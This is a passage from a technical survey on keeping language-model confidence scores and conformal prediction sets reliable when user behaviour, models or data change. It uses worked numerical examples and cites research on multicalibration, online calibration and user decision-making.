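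Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, extend the same reweighting idea to conformal prediction, which gives sets of answers in place of scores.

### Weightings that depend on the outcome

Universal adaptability assumes that the chance of a correct answer to each input stays the same. In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption by letting the weighting depend on the outcome as well as the input. The system needs the outcomes only to fit the correction, so it can still score new answers before anyone has checked them.

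In practice, the developer collects labelled data from several environments, such as different products or months, and pools them. Each environment has a weighting, which is how much more common each combination of input and outcome is there than in the pool. If the scores are multicalibrated for all these weightings with error α, then in every environment

Brier score ≤ best Brier score from any remapping of the scores + 2√α.

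In other words, recalibrating the scores separately for one environment would barely improve them. But because of the square root, α must be very small for this to hold. Even α = 0.0001 allows a loss of 0.02, twice the gain from scoring the two kinds of user separately in the example that opened this subject.

Such scores may also not exist. With ordinary groups, the true chance of a correct answer always satisfies every condition. But for the group whose accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.55, the original environment requires a score of 0.70 and the new one requires 0.55. If the system can't distinguish the conversations within the group, no score meets both conditions. Wu and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the weighting is the outcome and the score would have to predict every outcome perfectly.

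The solution is to use only features that relate to accuracy in the same way in every setting. If users' claims of certainty are a good guide to their accuracy in one product but worthless in another, the correction has to leave those claims out. The confidence scores then hold in both products, but they lose useful information in the first. Wu and colleagues' algorithm did better than existing methods at predicting poverty, income and power consumption in new settings, but they did not test it on language models.

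### New behaviours and model updates

Reweighting cannot produce a kind of input that the calibration set lacks. *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts* (Kern, Kim and Zhou, 2024), which applies the method to the effects of medical treatments, therefore requires the weights to be finite. If users start pasting in another chatbot's answer and asking which answer is right, a detector might file these messages under "suggests an answer" and give them a score of 0.70. But that score comes from people's suggestions, and the other chatbot's answers may be right much more often.

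A model update changes the answers. If the new version follows wrong suggestions less often, accuracy in the suggestion group might rise from 0.70 to 0.85, and the old confidence score would be 15 points too low. The raw scores may also change meaning, so a patch for answers scored 0.80 could apply to a different set of answers. Changes in the facts have a similar effect even without an update, since the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change overnight.

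After an update, the developer can run the saved questions through the new model and grade the new answers. This works well for first turns, but a saved objection is harder to reuse because the user was objecting to the old model's reply, and the new model may have said something else.

### Updating the scores as labels arrive

Online multicalibration replaces the single calibration set with a continuing stream of labels. In each round:

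1. The system sees an input and notes which groups it belongs to.
2. It chooses probabilities for several possible scores.
3. It draws one of these scores at random and attaches it to the answer.
4. It learns whether the answer was correct and updates its records.

The error after T rounds is the total gap between scores and outcomes, summed over score levels, in the group where this sum is largest. The guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs and outcomes, even one an adversary designs with full knowledge of the algorithm, so it covers covariate shift, concept shift and model updates.

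The random draw makes this possible. If the adversary could predict the score exactly, it could make the answer wrong whenever the score was 0.5 or more and right whenever it was lower. Every score would then be off by at least 0.5.

*Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that starts with one interval of scores, from 0 to 1, and uses the midpoint as its score. For each group and interval, it keeps one weight for scores that have been too low and another for scores that have been too high. It then picks the probabilities in step 2 so that, whether the next answer is right or wrong, the weighted error can't grow by more than a rounding allowance. This takes a small calculation with two constraints, one for each outcome.

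The algorithm splits an interval of width w in half once it has used that interval about L/w² times, where L grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds and groups. At that point, the rounding error from the interval's width is about as large as the random error in its outcomes. An interval of width 1/4 needs 16 times as many uses as the original interval before it splits, so the scores become finer only where there is enough data.

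In the worst case, the total error over T labelled interactions grows as about T^(2/3), so the average error per interaction is about 1/T^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.1 after 1,000 interactions and 0.01 after a million. A fixed calibration set with the same number of labels gives the same figures, but its guarantee assumes a stable population.

The average error falls faster if accuracy stays constant except for a few sudden changes, which is a reasonable description of a model that is updated occasionally. If those changes divide the T rounds into J periods, the total error for all users taken together grows as about √(JT). With a million labels and four periods, the average error would be about 0.002 instead of 0.01.

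*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, in general, no algorithm can guarantee error that grows more slowly than T^(2/3). The proof relies on either groups that depend on the score or a number of groups that grows with T. For a short, fixed list of user behaviours, a developer can run a separate calibration algorithm in each cell, as with a fixed calibration set. The error then grows no faster than for ordinary online calibration, whose best possible rate lies between T^0.54 and slightly below T^(2/3).

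The constants still matter. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) gives an explicit bound on the error in each slice, weighted by the slice's share of all interactions. With G groups and n score levels, it is essentially

4√(ln(2Gn) / T).

For ten groups and ten levels, this is 0.092 after 10,000 labels and 0.0092 after a million. At 0.0092, the gap can still be 9 points in a slice that makes up a tenth of all interactions.

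Predicting several quantities at once takes more labels here too. If reviewers mark answers as right, partly right or wrong, reaching an average error of 0.01 takes about 100 million labels in the worst case. The algorithm in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) needs fewer when the probabilities vary in only a few ways.

A good long-run average can also hide errors over shorter periods. Suppose answers scored 0.70 are right 60% of the time in spring and 80% in autumn, with equal numbers in each season. The total error at that level is zero, even though the score was wrong in both seasons. Huang and colleagues' algorithm tracks errors from every possible starting point, which helps it detect a recent change. A developer can also add each month to the list of groups.

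### Late and missing labels

All of this depends on finding out whether answers were correct. A weather forecaster knows by the next day whether it rained, but a company running a chatbot may never find out whether an answer was right, because most users leave without saying. If the company pays for 500 labels a day, it has 1,000 after two days but needs about five and a half years to collect a million. A change in user behaviour that lasts a week could be over before the scores have adjusted to it.

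*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the first guarantee for delayed labels. In its example, a doctor estimates each patient's chance of having a disease but learns the truth only at a follow-up visit, and must see other patients in the meantime. The delays can be unpredictable and differ between patients. The method has one part that learns from past errors, which can be any standard algorithm that tolerates delays, and a second part that turns the algorithm's current output into a score. Only the first part has to wait for labels, so delays add only as much error to the method as they add to that algorithm.

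The guarantee applies to the long run, but an estimate based on the labels that have arrived so far can still mislead. Suppose 80% of answers are right, but users report mistakes within a day while reviewers take a week to confirm correct answers. On the first day, every label is "incorrect". *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which covers monitoring of conformal systems that look up documents, shows that late labels don't harm its guarantee if the delay is unrelated to the outcome. User complaints clearly fail this condition. Reviewing a random sample of answers and waiting until the whole batch is finished would meet it, but updates would be slower.

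### Users who react to the score

Displaying a score can change what users do. Huang and colleagues' online guarantee allows the outcome to depend on everything that happened earlier and on the probabilities in step 2, but not on the score that the system then draws. Factual questions meet this condition because the model has already written its answer when the score appears, so the score can't change whether the current answer is right. A forecast might not meet it. If a chatbot gives a 30% chance that a negotiation will succeed, the user may walk away because of that number, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

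The score can still affect the next turn. Suppose half of a model's answers have a score of 0.9 and half have 0.5, both scores are accurate, and the model always stands by its answer when a user disputes it. Before the company displays the scores, users dispute 20% of answers at random, so the model's replies to disputes are right 70% of the time. Once users can see the scores, they dispute 5% of the answers scored 0.9 and 35% of those scored 0.5. The total number of disputes stays the same, but the replies are now right only 55% of the time. A correction that gives every reply to a dispute a score of 0.70 is therefore 15 percentage points too high from the day the scores are displayed.

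The developer can prevent this error by adding the previously displayed score to the features that define the groups, since accuracy at each earlier score hasn't changed. It also makes sense to collect the calibration set from users who can see the scores, and to check it again after any large change to the scores.

Using people's reactions as labels is riskier. Suppose answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and users accept all the right answers and, because the score is high, half of the wrong ones. The recorded accuracy is then 95%, and an online algorithm will raise the score to match. Users who see the higher score may accept still more mistakes, which would raise the score again. The scores would be well calibrated to what users believe, so an audit that relied on the same reactions would miss the error.

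## Do conformal methods hold up better?

A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be right without changing it. In conformal prediction, the developer chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and the system adjusts its output to meet it, usually by returning a set of possible answers. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct answer, so a 10% error rate means 90% coverage. This coverage is guaranteed even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but the guarantee is an average over all users and assumes that new questions resemble earlier ones.

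### From calibration scores to answer sets

The most common version is split conformal prediction. It needs a calibration set of questions with known answers and a nonconformity score, which is high when an answer fits badly with the model's output. For multiple-choice questions, the score is usually 1 minus the probability that the model gives to an option. With 999 calibration questions and a 10% error rate, the procedure is:

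1. Compute the score of the correct option for each calibration question.
2. Sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new question, return every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the 900th score is 0.85. The set then contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains the first two. If one option has a probability of 0.97, the set contains only that option. If the probabilities are 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20, the set contains all four.

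To prove this, we rank the score of the new question's correct option together with the 999 old scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. Without ties, the probability that it is among the lowest 900, and therefore below the threshold, is exactly 90%.

In general, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest of n scores, where α is the error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) explains that coverage is then at least 1 − α, and that without ties it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). With eight calibration questions and a 10% error rate, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every option.

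The argument requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This can fail if the users change, or if the calibration set contains many turns from the same few conversations, because those turns resemble each other. Drawing one turn at random from each conversation avoids the second problem.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 999 questions, the long-run coverage of the threshold from any one set is typically within about one percentage point of 90%.

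### Long answers with claims removed

A system can't list every possible free-text answer, so for long answers it removes doubtful claims instead. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. One model splits the answer into separate claims, and a scorer rates how likely each claim is to be true. For each calibration answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim. With 999 answers and a 10% error rate, the threshold is the 900th smallest cut-off, and the system deletes every claim that scores at or below it. On average, at least 90% of the filtered answers contain no false claims.

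An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts towards the target. Suppose the filter empties 30% of answers and meets the 90% target exactly. Then 60% of all answers contain text that is entirely true, so a user who receives any text gets a fully correct answer 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure how often the filter leaves any text and whether that text is enough to answer the question. They found that strict targets often made the output much less useful on biographies, mathematics problems and search queries.

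The filter has to be strict because one false claim makes a whole answer count as wrong. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, applied it to answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model, on eight subjects such as films and landmarks. With a target of only 80%, a single threshold removed about 84% of the claims and left fewer than four per answer. Most of the removed claims were true, and they made up 82% of all the true claims.

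### Coverage within groups

Average coverage can hide the same differences between users as average calibration does. If half of all users suggest an answer, 90% coverage overall could mean 82% for them and 98% for everyone else.

Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every possible input, but earlier proofs show that no useful method can guarantee this from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. Gibbs and colleagues start by rewriting the ideal as a condition on averages:

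E[w(X) · (C − 0.9)] = 0 for every weighting w,

where C is 1 if the set contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. They then require the condition only for a chosen class of weightings. If the only weighting is 1 for everyone, the result is ordinary 90% coverage. A weighting that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it requires 90% coverage within that group.

Multiaccuracy requires E[g(X) · (Y − f(X))] = 0 for every group g. As Gibbs and colleagues point out, the conformal guarantee has almost the same formula, with coverage in place of correctness and the fixed target in place of the confidence score. A developer therefore still has to decide which behaviours to list as groups, and the guarantee doesn't protect users who dispute an answer if no group reflects that behaviour.

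As with multiaccuracy, a regression with one adjustment per group finds the thresholds. It minimises the pinball loss instead of the Brier score. For a 10% error rate, this loss is 0.9 times the gap between the threshold and the correct answer's score when the threshold is too low, and 0.1 times the gap when it is too high. Raising a group's threshold slightly therefore adds 0.1 per unit for each case already covered and removes 0.9 per unit for each case missed. The loss is lowest when these changes cancel, which happens at nine covered cases for every miss, or 90% coverage. Because every group has its own adjustment, this holds for all groups at once, even if they overlap.

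A regression fitted only to old data can fall short of 90% on new questions. Gibbs and colleagues therefore include the new question in the regression, treating each candidate answer in turn as the correct one. Average coverage in every group is then at least 90%. Without ties, it is at most

0.9 + k / ((n + 1) · s),

where k is the number of groups, n the number of calibration examples and s the group's share of all inputs. With ten groups and 999 examples, a group that makes up half of the inputs has coverage between 90% and 92%. For a group that makes up 1%, the upper limit is above 100% and therefore rules nothing out. Those users still get their 90%, but their sets may be much larger than necessary. A randomised version achieves exactly 90% in every group. Both versions have to solve a regression problem for every new question, which takes more computation than looking up a fixed threshold.

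A weighting can also describe a new population. The guarantee therefore holds under any change in the mix of inputs whose weighting is in the chosen class, as with universal adaptability.

The guarantee is weaker than multicalibration in one respect, because it averages over sets of different sizes. Suppose a group receives 600 sets with one answer and 400 with several. If 85% of the single answers are right and 97.5% of the larger sets contain the right answer, coverage is 90%, but users who see a single answer get a wrong one 15% of the time.

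### Wrong suggestions and rare groups

Unlike a confidence score, conformal prediction can protect the group of users who suggest a wrong answer. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows groups to depend on the correct answer as well as the input. This is possible because the system tests each candidate answer separately and assigns the case to the group it would belong to if that candidate were right.

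Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and adds, "It's Sydney, isn't it?" The model gives Sydney a probability of 0.80, Canberra 0.12, Melbourne 0.05 and Perth 0.03. With a single cut-off of 0.15, the prediction set contains only Sydney. But the developer could set separate cut-offs for right and wrong suggestions. If Canberra were correct, the user's suggestion would be wrong, so Canberra only has to meet the cut-off for wrong suggestions, which might be 0.10. The set then contains both Sydney and Canberra. A confidence score is a single number that has to cover both the case where the suggestion is right and the case where it is wrong. The experiments by Bairaktari and colleagues involved income and toxic comments, so they don't show how large the sets would be in conversations like this.

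Their method fits one regression in advance instead of one per question. With k groups and n labelled examples, the gap between actual and target coverage in a group with share s is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(1/s) · [C√(k/n) + k/n + b√(2 ln(4/δ)/n)],

where b is the larger of α and 1 − α, and C is a constant whose value the proof doesn't give. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, this is √(k/n)/s. With ten groups and 10,000 labels, it comes to 6 points for a group that makes up half of the data and 32 points for one that makes up a tenth. For a 1% group it is over 300 points, which is no limit at all. A group ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many labels for the same limit.

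Rare groups usually do better than this in practice. The 10,000 labels would include about 100 from a 1% group, and a threshold fitted to those 100 alone would typically miss its target by about 3 percentage points. Oversampling the group would reduce the error further, as it does for confidence scores.

If errors are weighted by group size, reaching an error of ε takes about k/ε² labels, compared with 1/ε³ for multicalibration. Fewer labels are needed because the method checks one coverage rate per group instead of accuracy at every confidence level, so the reduction comes partly from a weaker guarantee.

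In the test on toxic comments, which had 16 overlapping groups, the method had the lowest average coverage error once the calibration set contained more than about 500 examples per group. With 250 per group, it did worse than a simpler method that used one threshold for toxic comments and another for the rest.

### Learning the groups from the prompt

Rubashevskii and colleagues avoid named groups. They use part of the calibration data to train a small neural network to predict, from an embedding of the prompt, how strict the filter should be. They divide each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction, then use the rest of the calibration data to choose one threshold for the adjusted scores. The average guarantee holds however poor the network's predictions are, because the data used to choose the threshold was not used to train the network.

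The table shows how far coverage was from the 80% target, in percentage points, averaged over the eight subjects.

| Method | Needs to know the subject? | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | No | 3.60 | 6.45 |
| Adaptive | No | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| An earlier group-conditional method | Yes | 1.63 | 2.12 |
| Separate threshold for each subject | Yes | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Coverage improved most in the worst case, Gemma's answers about artworks, where it rose from 65% to 81%. But these figures are averages over 100 random divisions of the data, and a developer has only one calibration set. From one division to another, the adaptive method's coverage for a subject typically varied by 5 or 6 points, compared with 3 to 5 for the single threshold. Some of this variation is noise from testing on only about 90 answers per subject.

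Embeddings capture subjects better than they capture user behaviour, so here too a developer would benefit from supplying behaviour features directly. Separate thresholds for each group did best here, and they are simple to set when the groups are known and don't overlap.

### Both methods on the same biographies

In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2025) had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people whose names came up in real Google searches. A language model split each biography into claims and labelled them true or false. The researchers defined 77 overlapping groups by attributes of the person, such as sex, and by pairs of attributes. They used 80% of the people for calibration and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

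For individual claims, they compared ordinary calibration with the patching algorithm and with a logistic regression that adds one adjustment per group to Platt scaling. The table gives Llama 2's typical (root-mean-square) gap between confidence and accuracy in its worst group, in percentage points, calculated from the published squared errors.

| Raw score | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Platt scaling | Patching | Regression with groups |
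|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 65 | 28 | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| P(True) | 45 | 26 | 25 | 13 | 8 |
| Confidence rating from 1 to 5 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 11 | 9 |

With repeated sampling, ordinary Platt scaling had a typical gap of only 1.5 points across all claims, but a gap of 24 points in the worst group. Adding the groups to the regression cut the worst-group gap to 8 points and lowered the overall Brier score from 0.152 to 0.143. This version did better than patching for every score and both models. Mistral's results were similar.

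For whole biographies, Liu and Wu used conformal filtering with coverage targets from 50% to 90%. Ordinary conformal methods met their targets almost exactly overall, but the average error across the 77 groups was as high as 10 points. Versions that took the groups into account reduced this error for both models and all three raw scores.

The improvement was smaller than for calibration, where some errors fell by a factor of ten. Part of the difference arises because the calibration errors are squared and the coverage errors are not, and a tenfold fall in a squared error is only about a threefold fall in percentage points. Liu and Wu suggest that the conformal methods may also have done worse because their calibration set was smaller. Each biography provides a label for every claim, but only one cut-off for the conformal threshold. They also suggest that the conformal problem may simply be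 harder.

These groups describe the subject of a biography, and every request had the same form. The results support giving either method information about groups, but they don't show which method would work better when a user argues.

### When the mix of questions changes

If a developer knows how the population has changed, weighted conformal prediction can correct for the change by reweighting the calibration examples to match the new traffic. The threshold is then a weighted percentile of the old scores. The new question also gets some weight, and its score is treated as infinite because its correct answer is unknown. If that weight exceeds 10% of the total, a 90% threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every option.

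Suppose a calibration set of 1,000 examples includes 10 disputes, and disputes then grow from 1% to 50% of traffic. Each dispute gets a weight of 50, and every other example gets about 0.5. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls from 1,000 to about 40. For a new dispute, the reserved share is 50/1,050, or 4.8%, so the method still works, with somewhat larger sets. If the calibration set had only 100 examples, one of them a dispute, the reserved share would be 33%, and every set shown after a dispute would contain all the options.

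For prompts in general, nobody knows the right weights. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates them by training a classifier to tell embeddings of new prompts from embeddings of old ones. Old prompts that it misclassifies as new get high weights. This needs a batch of new prompts but no labels for them. To keep the prediction sets from growing too large, the method also replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set.

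They calibrated on one of 17 MMLU subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models. Ordinary conformal prediction's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs for every model, and below it on more than half of the pairs for several models. Weighting raised every model's median coverage, helping most where ordinary coverage was worst, and made the prediction sets modestly larger.

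However, the weighted method's guarantee falls below 90% by an amount that depends on how much the scores differ between old and new questions. The developer can't measure that difference without labels. Lin and colleagues tested changes of subject and left changes of style for later work.

Unlabelled data can give some warning of lost coverage. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses the fact that the correct option's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all the options. This limits how far the unknown scores can have moved, and so how much coverage can have been lost. The method chooses weights that make the limit on lost coverage as small as possible. It reduced coverage errors in image recognition, but the limits can be loose. If a chatbot gives one option a probability of 98%, the scores run from 0.02 to almost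 1, a range too wide to narrow down the correct option's score much.

### When the model's scores change

Weighting the questions doesn't help when the questions stay the same and the model's probabilities change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the model and the questions fixed and varied only temperature, which controls how extreme the probabilities are, and quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They tested eight small models on four sets of questions, with 12 combinations of settings.

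On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, average coverage was 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. The researchers then used the model at a low temperature and coarse quantisation, but calibrated with each of the other 11 combinations of settings. Coverage fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. The corresponding figures for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%.

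Changing the temperature can change which options are in the prediction set. For example, halving it squares the options' probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.25, the second option is in the set before the change but not after it. A recalibrated confidence score would have the same problem if it used these probabilities.

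The effect was hard to predict. On one classification task, average coverage with the wrong calibration ranged from 80% for one model to 95% for another. Using the most lenient of the 12 thresholds restored coverage in nearly every case, but with larger prediction sets. Doula and Mühlhäuser recommend reporting the settings along with the coverage. A developer who controls the settings can avoid the problem by recalibrating whenever the settings change.

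Social pressure can also change a model's scores. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models were shown others unanimously giving a wrong answer to the same question. A calibration set of single questions therefore can't guarantee coverage in conversations where people push back. Adding such conversations to the calibration set, with a group for each kind of pressure, would restore coverage for the kinds included.

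If labels keep arriving, an online version of conformal prediction can adjust the threshold after each one. With a target error rate of 10%, it raises the threshold by 0.9 of a small step after a miss and lowers it by 0.1 of a step after a success. The threshold can only stay within its normal range if about one case in ten is a miss, so long-run coverage approaches 90% even when the population or the model changes. This is simpler than online multicalibration and doesn't need randomised scores. But it still needs labels to arrive promptly, and a single threshold for everybody can reach 90% coverage overall while missing too often for some users and giving others unnecessarily large sets.

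### Choosing between a score and a set

The table compares multicalibration with conformal prediction that uses the same list of groups.

| | Multicalibrated confidence score | Group-conditional conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A number beside one answer | A set of answers, or an answer with claims removed |
| Guarantee within each group | Confidence equals accuracy at every confidence level | Coverage meets one chosen rate, averaged over all set sizes |
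| What reviewers must supply | Whether the answer given was right | The correct answer, or a label for every claim |
| Labels for a size-weighted error of ε | About 1/ε³ | About k/ε² for k groups |
| A listed behaviour becomes more common | Scores stay valid | Coverage stays valid |
| An unlisted change, or a model update | Scores can be wrong without warning | Coverage can fall without warning |
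| Typical way of being useless | Nearly every answer gets the same score | The set contains everything, or the answer is empty |

Neither method holds up better when user behaviour changes in ways the developer didn't anticipate. Conformal prediction gives a stronger guarantee from a limited calibration set, because its average guarantee holds for any sample size and any raw score. When the model is poor, it meets that guarantee by making the output larger or emptier, whereas a confidence score always leaves the user with an answer.

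Conformal sets suit the parts of a chat assistant that choose from a short list. A bank's assistant might sort each message into one of 20 types of request, act if the set contains one type, and ask the customer a question if it contains two or three. The bank would need to check the error rate among single-type sets separately, because the overall guarantee doesn't apply to them on their own. Sets are much less useful for yes-or-no questions, because a set with more than one answer contains both and rules nothing out.

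A confidence score is a better fit for open questions with one short answer, because the possible answers are too numerous to list and users can apply their own standards to the same score. A score of 0.7 might be enough for someone settling a bet but would not be enough for someone checking a drug dose.

For long answers, the choice between filtering claims and showing them with scores depends on whether a missing fact does less harm than a false one. Filtering might suit a short safety notice, but an assistant that deletes four-fifths of its true claims would frustrate most people. It could instead show every claim with a multicalibrated score, which the biography experiments make possible. A developer can also combine the two methods, because a conformal filter works with any claim score. The developer would multicalibrate the scores on one set of labelled answers and choose the filter's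 threshold on another. If the corrected scores separate true claims from false ones more sharply, the filter can meet the same target while deleting fewer true claims.

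## What may a person conclude from a multicalibrated confidence score?

Suppose a user suggests an answer on a follow-up turn, and the reply has a multicalibrated score of 0.65. The user can conclude that about 65% of answers with this score are correct, both overall and within each group the developer listed, such as follow-up turns. The user doesn't need to know which groups those are.

The score is still an average over many answers, not the chance that this one is right given everything the user knows. Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%. This is possible because each number averages over a different set of days. Two developers who list different groups can likewise attach different scores to the same answer. A pharmacist who notices that a reply confuses two drugs should ignore its score of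 0.9, because the score averages over many answers without that mistake.

### What a better score is worth

Gopalan and Hu also explain why calibration is useful for decisions. Suppose that carrying an umbrella needlessly counts as a loss of 0.1 and getting wet as a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry an umbrella whenever that chance is at least 10%. If a forecast is calibrated, the same threshold is the best rule for anyone who decides using only the forecast.

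Accepting a chatbot's answer works the same way. Suppose the user gains 1 by accepting a correct answer, loses 3 by accepting a wrong one, and gains nothing by rejecting the answer. If the answer has probability p of being correct, accepting it gains p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average, so accepting is better than rejecting when p is above 0.75. The table applies this to the four equally common kinds of interaction from the worked example of patching.

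| Kind of interaction | Accuracy | Average gain if accepted | Decision with a flat score of 0.80 | Decision with multicalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.95 | 0.80 | Accept | Accept |
| Follow-up turn only | 0.85 | 0.40 | Accept | Accept |
| Suggestion only | 0.75 | 0.00 | Accept | Either |
| Both | 0.65 | −0.40 | Accept | Reject |
| **Average gain** | | | **0.20** | **0.30** |

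The flat score is calibrated overall, and a user who relies on it does best by accepting every answer. The multicalibrated scores raise the average gain by half, entirely because the user now rejects the last kind of answer.

The benefit of multicalibrated scores depends on how large the loss from a wrong answer is. If the loss is 1, accepting an answer is worthwhile when confidence is above 0.5, so the user accepts everything with either set of scores. If the loss is 9, the threshold is 0.9. The user then rejects every answer and gains nothing with the flat score, but can pick out the one kind worth accepting with the multicalibrated scores, for an average gain of 0.125.

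Scores can be useful without being exact. In the worked example, a user who lost 3 for each mistake would still gain 0.30 on average with the scores reached after only three patches (0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.70).

However, an unlisted overlap between groups can cancel this benefit. In the earlier example, a constant score of 0.80 hid accuracies of 0.90 and 0.70. If accepting a wrong answer loses 3, a user who relies on this score accepts every answer, for an average gain of 0.20. Rejecting the less accurate half would raise the average gain across all answers to 0.30.

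### When the user has private knowledge

Users often have their own view of an answer, perhaps based on facts that they haven't told the model. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that trusting an answer more when either the score or one's own confidence is higher is not always the best policy, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated and people's own confidence is a reasonable guide.

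Here is an invented example. The four combinations are equally common, and each entry gives the accuracy.

| | User doubts the answer | User believes the answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Score of 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.80 | |

Both scores are calibrated, and answers are right more often when the user believes them than when the user doubts them. Yet among the answers the user believes, those scored 0.8 are right less often than those scored 0.6. With a loss of 3 for a wrong answer, the best policy is to accept the two combinations with 90% accuracy and reject the others, including answers that have both a high score and the user's support. This gains 0.30 on average. A user who always trusts higher scores more can gain at most 0.25, by rejecting only the answers that are scored 0.6 and that they doubt. Deciding on the score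 alone gains 0.10.

More data wouldn't necessarily solve this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can remain even when the score equals the true chance of a correct answer given everything the model can see, because the user's confidence may depend on something the model can't see.

Their solution is multicalibration with the user's own confidence levels as the groups. In the example, the system would replace the two scores with 0.30 and 0.90 for users who doubt the answer, and with 0.90 and 0.70 for those who believe it. Accepting everything above 0.75 then gives the full 0.30. They prove that, in general, this kind of multicalibration makes it nearly optimal to trust higher numbers more. With the stakes used here, that policy loses at most 5.5α if, apart from a small share of cases, a higher pair of confidence values is never more than α less accurate than a lower pair.

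The groups don't overlap, because a user has only one level of confidence at a time. A developer can therefore run histogram binning separately for each level.

The theory assumes that decisions and outcomes are yes-or-no, that people want the highest average gain, and that their confidence has a few distinct levels. The correction also has to use people's confidence before they see the score. A chatbot doesn't normally know whether a user believes its answer, so it would have to ask or guess from the message. SyRoUP's groups are a rough version of this, but they record how sure users are of their own suggestion, which may differ from the model's answer.

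People seem to weigh their own confidence against an AI's. In an experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of participants' initial confidence lowered their odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first checked their theory against existing records of 471 people who classified paintings, sarcastic comments, cities and incomes with AI advice. People with advice did better than the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task where the AI's confidence conflicted least with people's own confidence. Because this compares different tasks, something else about the city task could explain the result.

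A later experiment kept the task the same. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw a calibrated AI probability and could change their guess. In one group, the experimenters biased the visible cards so that players' confidence would conflict with the AI's. The largest reversal, in which higher confidence went with lower accuracy, was 0.20.

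Multicalibrating over players' confidence with data from 302 other players reduced this to 0.12. Players then chose the better colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been the better colour but weak otherwise. Groups whose cards naturally produced less conflict did at least 15 points better after a poor first guess, so a more thorough correction might help more. But those players also saw different cards, which could account for part of the difference.

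### Scores that allow for what the user has said

A user can also reply to a score with one of their own. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies a doctor and a model that take turns stating the probability of an outcome. The model has learned from many more patients, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to record, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

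Conversation calibration applies separately to each round. Among all the cases in a round where the doctor's last number was 0.6 and the model replied with 0.8, the outcome must occur 80% of the time. This is multicalibration with groups defined by the other party's last message. It ignores earlier messages, which keeps the number of groups manageable. If each message is one of ten possible numbers, a five-message conversation has 100,000 possible histories, but its last two messages have only 100 possible combinations.

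A user who has said "I'd put it at 60%" can then use the model's 0.8 as it is. That score already takes the 60% into account, so averaging the two numbers would make the estimate worse. The user still has reason to adjust the 0.8 if they know something relevant that their 60% didn't convey.

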